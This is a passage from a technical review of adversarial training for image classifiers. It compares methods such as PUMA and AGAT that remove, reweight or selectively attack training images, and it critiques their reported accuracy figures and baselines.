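| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
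|---|---|---|
| None | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Random 22% | 87.64% | 58.27% |
| Hardest 12% | 86.05% | 58.40% |
| Easiest 22% | 88.87% | 57.40% |
| Hardest 12% and easiest 22% | 87.13% | 58.39% |

Removing the hard images lowered standard accuracy by 1.82 points without improving robustness. Robust accuracy fell by 0.17 points, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. When Maroto and Frossard removed larger shares of the hardest images, the final network was less robust than one trained after removing the same number at random.

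The result was the opposite for the first 100 to 150 epochs, when removing hard images gave better robustness than removing random ones. Maroto and Frossard say that the network had not yet seen enough new images. But after 100 epochs, training had drawn 3.5 million images from a pool of one million generated ones, so the network must already have seen nearly the whole pool. The length of training may matter more than the number of different images.

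Robust overfitting is another possible explanation. On the original dataset, hard images did most of their damage through robust overfitting, which large amounts of generated data can prevent. If the added data has already prevented it, removing hard images would bring little further improvement.

### A perceptron model

Maroto and Frossard explain their results with a perceptron, a linear classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Each sample consists of 200 random numbers, and its true label is the sign of the first one, so its margin, or distance from the true boundary, is the absolute value of that number. The perceptron must learn this rule from training samples that an attack has altered.

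Without an attack, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Removing the samples with the largest margins improves on this if there are more than about 400 samples. The error then falls exponentially as the number of samples grows, because samples near the decision boundary show most precisely where it lies.

An attack with a budget of 0.01 can push a sample with a margin below 0.01 across the true boundary, which makes its label wrong. Only about 0.8% of all samples lie that close to the boundary, but removing the easy samples and keeping only the 10% with the smallest margins raises the share of wrong labels to about 8%.

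Removing the hard samples eliminates these errors but also discards the most informative samples. With enough data, the perceptron then does no better than it would without removal, and sometimes does worse. Maroto and Frossard recovered the exponential improvement by removing both the samples with margins below the attack budget and those with the largest margins.

The same method failed on CIFAR-10 (last row of the table). Robust accuracy was about the same as after removing random images, and standard accuracy was slightly lower. Nobody knows the true boundary between photographs of deer and horses, so the true margins are unknown too. Maroto and Frossard suspect that many of the hardest 12% of images still match their labels after an attack, and that removing them discards useful data.

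### PUMA

Their method, PUMA (short for "pruning margin"), keeps the hard images and attacks them more weakly:

1. Take a network that has already had adversarial training.
2. Estimate each image's margin m with DeepFool, an attack that moves an image step by step towards the network's nearest decision boundary. The margin is positive if the network classifies the image correctly and negative if it does not.
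3. Remove the images with the largest margins, which are the easiest.
4. Train a new network on the rest, and give each image its own budget:

εᵢ = mᵢ, limited to the range from −ε to +ε

With the usual ε of 8/255, an image with a margin of 20/255 gets the full attack. A margin of 3/255 reduces the budget to 3/255, just enough to reach the boundary. With a margin of −2/255, the perturbation instead changes the image by up to 2/255 to lower the loss, which makes the given label easier to learn.

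| Training of the ResNet-18 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, all images | 87.87% | 58.57% |
| Individual budgets, all images | 89.91% | 58.18% |
| Individual budgets, easiest fifth removed | 90.65% | 58.42% |
| The same, with margins from a network trained on the generated images too | 91.37% | 58.53% |

PUMA raised standard accuracy by 3.5 points without a measurable loss of robustness. Most of the gain came from the individual budgets. In the first three rows, which use the same margins, the budgets account for 2.04 points and removal for 0.74.

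Individual budgets matter mainly for the hardest images. After removing the easiest 22% of images by difficulty score, Maroto and Frossard set individual budgets only for those that a network had misclassified in every epoch. Standard accuracy rose from 88.87% to 90.66%, and robust accuracy from 57.40% to 58.15%. Setting individual budgets for all the remaining images gave almost the same result. So the network can still learn from the hardest images if the attack is weakened, even though they do harm under a full attack. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' finding that hard images contribute mainly to standard accuracy.

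The robustness figures need confirmation with AutoAttack, because methods that treat some images differently from others can appear more robust than they are when tested with a single gradient attack. PUMA's results also depend heavily on the network that measures the margins. Maroto and Frossard got the best results with margins from a network that had the same design and training data as the new one. Margins from a much larger network, trained on 50 million generated images, gave only 88.83% standard and 54.80% robust accuracy. They attribute the difference to the match in design and training data. If they are right, getting the full benefit requires training a robust network first, although they suggest that a ready-made one will do.

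PUMA doesn't necessarily shorten training either. Each epoch uses 50,000 images regardless of pool size, so removing a fifth of the pool reduces the number of generated images but not the number of training steps. Maroto and Frossard tried to avoid the separate scoring stage by estimating margins during training. Without removing any images, this approach reached 90.87% standard and 57.49% robust accuracy. When they also removed easy images, training failed because the early estimates led the method to discard too many.

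### Larger photographs

Maroto and Frossard also tried PUMA on a subset of ImageNet-21K, a collection of labelled photographs much larger than the standard ImageNet. They merged related categories into 100 classes with about 5.3 million images in total. Each image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. DeepFool becomes slow with many classes, so they replaced it with a PGD-like attack that stops as soon as the network's prediction changes, then searched for the exact point where it changes.

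| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 38.28% | 14.56% |
| PUMA, no removal | 43.69% | 13.05% |
| PUMA, easiest 10% removed | 44.66% | 7.22% |

Individual budgets raised standard accuracy here by 5.41 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.51 points. Then removing the easiest tenth of the training samples almost halved the remaining robust accuracy.

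This may be because the network had little chance to learn to withstand strong attacks. More than 80% of the images had a margin below 8/255, so fewer than 20% were attacked at the full budget. Removing the 10% with the largest margins took away at least half of these. Most of the remaining images received weak attacks or perturbations that made them easier to classify.

On CIFAR-10, the network could do without some easy images because many others remained. Removing a fixed share is therefore a poor rule. It would be better to check first how many images can withstand the full attack.

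The networks in this test were small for the task and were trained on each image only about once. Maroto and Frossard expect larger networks and longer training to preserve more robustness, but have not tested this.

### When removal saves time

Removing images saves time only if scoring costs less than the training it avoids. In units of one full training run, the total cost is approximately

cost = cost of scoring + (1 − share of images removed)

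If scoring takes one full training run and 25% of the images are then removed, scoring and training together take the equivalent of 1.75 full runs. Profiling therefore saves computing time only if the scores are reused for several later runs.

Schmidt, Dhungel and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation*, reduce the cost by scoring only a random part of the dataset. They train a network on this part, score its images, and use the network's internal features to find the nearest scored neighbours of every other image. The score of a new image is

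S(x) = Σᵢ e^(−Dᵢ) · Sᵢ / Σᵢ e^(−Dᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the score of the i-th neighbour and Dᵢ its distance. With two neighbours at distances 0.5 and 1.0 and scores of 0.10 and 0.20, the new score is about 0.14, slightly closer to that of the nearer neighbour. If the scored part is 20% of the dataset and half of all images are then removed, the total cost is about 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 runs.

One of their scores, dynamic uncertainty, measures how much the probability of the labelled class fluctuates from epoch to epoch. They keep the images with the highest fluctuation, which removes both the images that the network always classifies confidently and those it never begins to learn.

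Schmidt and colleagues removed half the dataset in standard training on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64×64 pixels. With scores from a full run, scoring and training took 1,367 minutes and accuracy was 59.08%. With scores extrapolated from a tenth of the data, they took 581 minutes and accuracy was 58.51%, no better than the 58.56% from removing half the images at random, which needs no scoring. Scoring a fifth of the data and using a more elaborate method of extrapolation took 829 minutes and gave 58.89%.

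For adversarial training, they removed a quarter of CIFAR-10 and trained a WideResNet-28-10 on the rest with a budget of 8/255.

| Choice of images to remove | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.43% | 47.95% |
| Extrapolated scores | 80.86% | 50.39% |
| Scores from the full dataset | 81.95% | 52.26% |

Extrapolation improved on random removal by about half as much as full scoring did. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on all the images, so it doesn't show how much removing images reduced robustness.

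Schmidt and colleagues then extrapolated scores from CIFAR-10 to two million generated images and removed half of the images. Because the scores came from standard training on CIFAR-10, the procedure added less than 6% to the computation. With so much similar data, random removal did nearly as well. Robust accuracy was 63.56% after removal by score and 63.13% after random removal, while standard accuracy was 0.36 points lower after removal by score. Again there is no result for the full dataset, because adversarial training on all two million images required too much computation.

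The extrapolated scores are also least accurate for the problematic images that profiling is meant to find. On ImageNet, the largest errors were often on photographs with unusual backgrounds, several subjects or poor quality. Averaging over neighbours gives such images ordinary scores, so the method is better suited to finding redundant images than problematic ones.

### Attacking only some of the images

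Another way to save time is to keep all the images but attack only some of them, since the attack takes up most of the computation. Marcele Mendonça and others (2022) selected the samples to attack by their loss. Max Losch and others (2024) ranked them by the uncertainty of a standard classifier, and Youran Ye and others (2025) by the margin between the labelled class's score and the highest score among the other classes.

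In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) object that all of these scores use only the original image. They prove that a classifier's output can change very steeply near an image even when that image has a large margin and a tiny loss.

Their method, AGAT, makes a second version of each image by flipping it, shifting it, changing its shape or erasing part of it. It then measures

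s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖ / (‖x − x̃‖ + η)

where f gives the class scores before they become probabilities, x̃ is the second version and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that the scores changed a lot for the size of the change in the image. AGAT attacks the 20% or 30% of images in each batch with the highest values and trains on the rest unaltered.

The table gives results for a pre-activation ResNet-18, averaged over three runs. The training budget was 8/255, and the test attack was 50-step PGD.

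| Dataset | Method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | All images attacked | 73.87% | 36.09% | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | AGAT, 30% | 76.75% | 37.85% | 16.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | AGAT, 20% | 74.40% | 38.49% | 16.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | All images attacked | 43.54% | 14.21% | 36.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AGAT, 30% | 49.24% | 18.74% | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | AGAT, 20% | 47.56% | 18.27% | 16.0 |
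| Tiny-ImageNet | All images attacked | 37.18% | 8.81% | 230.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AGAT, 30% | 40.66% | 13.70% | 121.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | AGAT, 20% | 38.68% | 12.90% | 114.0 |

With 20% of images attacked, AGAT cut the total time, including scoring, by 14% on CIFAR-10, 56% on CIFAR-100 and 50% on Tiny-ImageNet. Attacking a random 20% gave robust accuracies of only 31.95%, 10.22% and 8.79%, so the choice of images mattered in this comparison.

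Scoring samples can also take more time than it saves. Selection by margin took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, more than five times as long as attacking every image, and the resulting model was no more robust than one trained on a random selection. Selection by loss was slower than full training on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, because it attacks every image before choosing which ones to learn from.

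AGAT could plausibly cut computation by more than half. Full PGD training runs the network forwards and backwards eleven times per image. When only 20% of images are attacked, the average drops to three times, plus two forward runs for scoring, which is about a third of the computation for full PGD training.

The robustness results are less convincing because the baseline is weak. Asante and colleagues' fully attacked network reached 36.09%, while Dong and colleagues measured 51.04% for the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 under 1,000 steps of PGD. Even standard training reached only 83.46% standard accuracy. Asante and colleagues evidently trained for much less time than usual, so their results may not hold for a fully trained network.

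The training times also cast doubt on the CIFAR-10 comparison. AGAT took about 16 minutes on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same number of images of the same size, but full training took almost twice as long on CIFAR-100. The fully attacked CIFAR-10 network may therefore have trained for only about half as many epochs as the CIFAR-100 one. If so, the small time saving on CIFAR-10 is an underestimate, but AGAT's lead in robustness there may come partly from longer training.

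The theory behind the score also has a weakness. Asante and colleagues prove that s(x) cannot exceed the network's steepest change in a neighbourhood that contains both the image and its flipped copy. But flipping a photograph usually changes its colour values by far more than 8/255, so this neighbourhood is much larger than the one an attacker can reach. A high score therefore need not mean that the network is unstable under attack.

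AGAT is consistent with the experiment that motivated MART, in which leaving correctly classified images unperturbed had little effect on robustness. A fairer test would train every method for the same number of epochs, enough for plain PGD training to reach its usual accuracy of about 50%, and measure robustness with AutoAttack.
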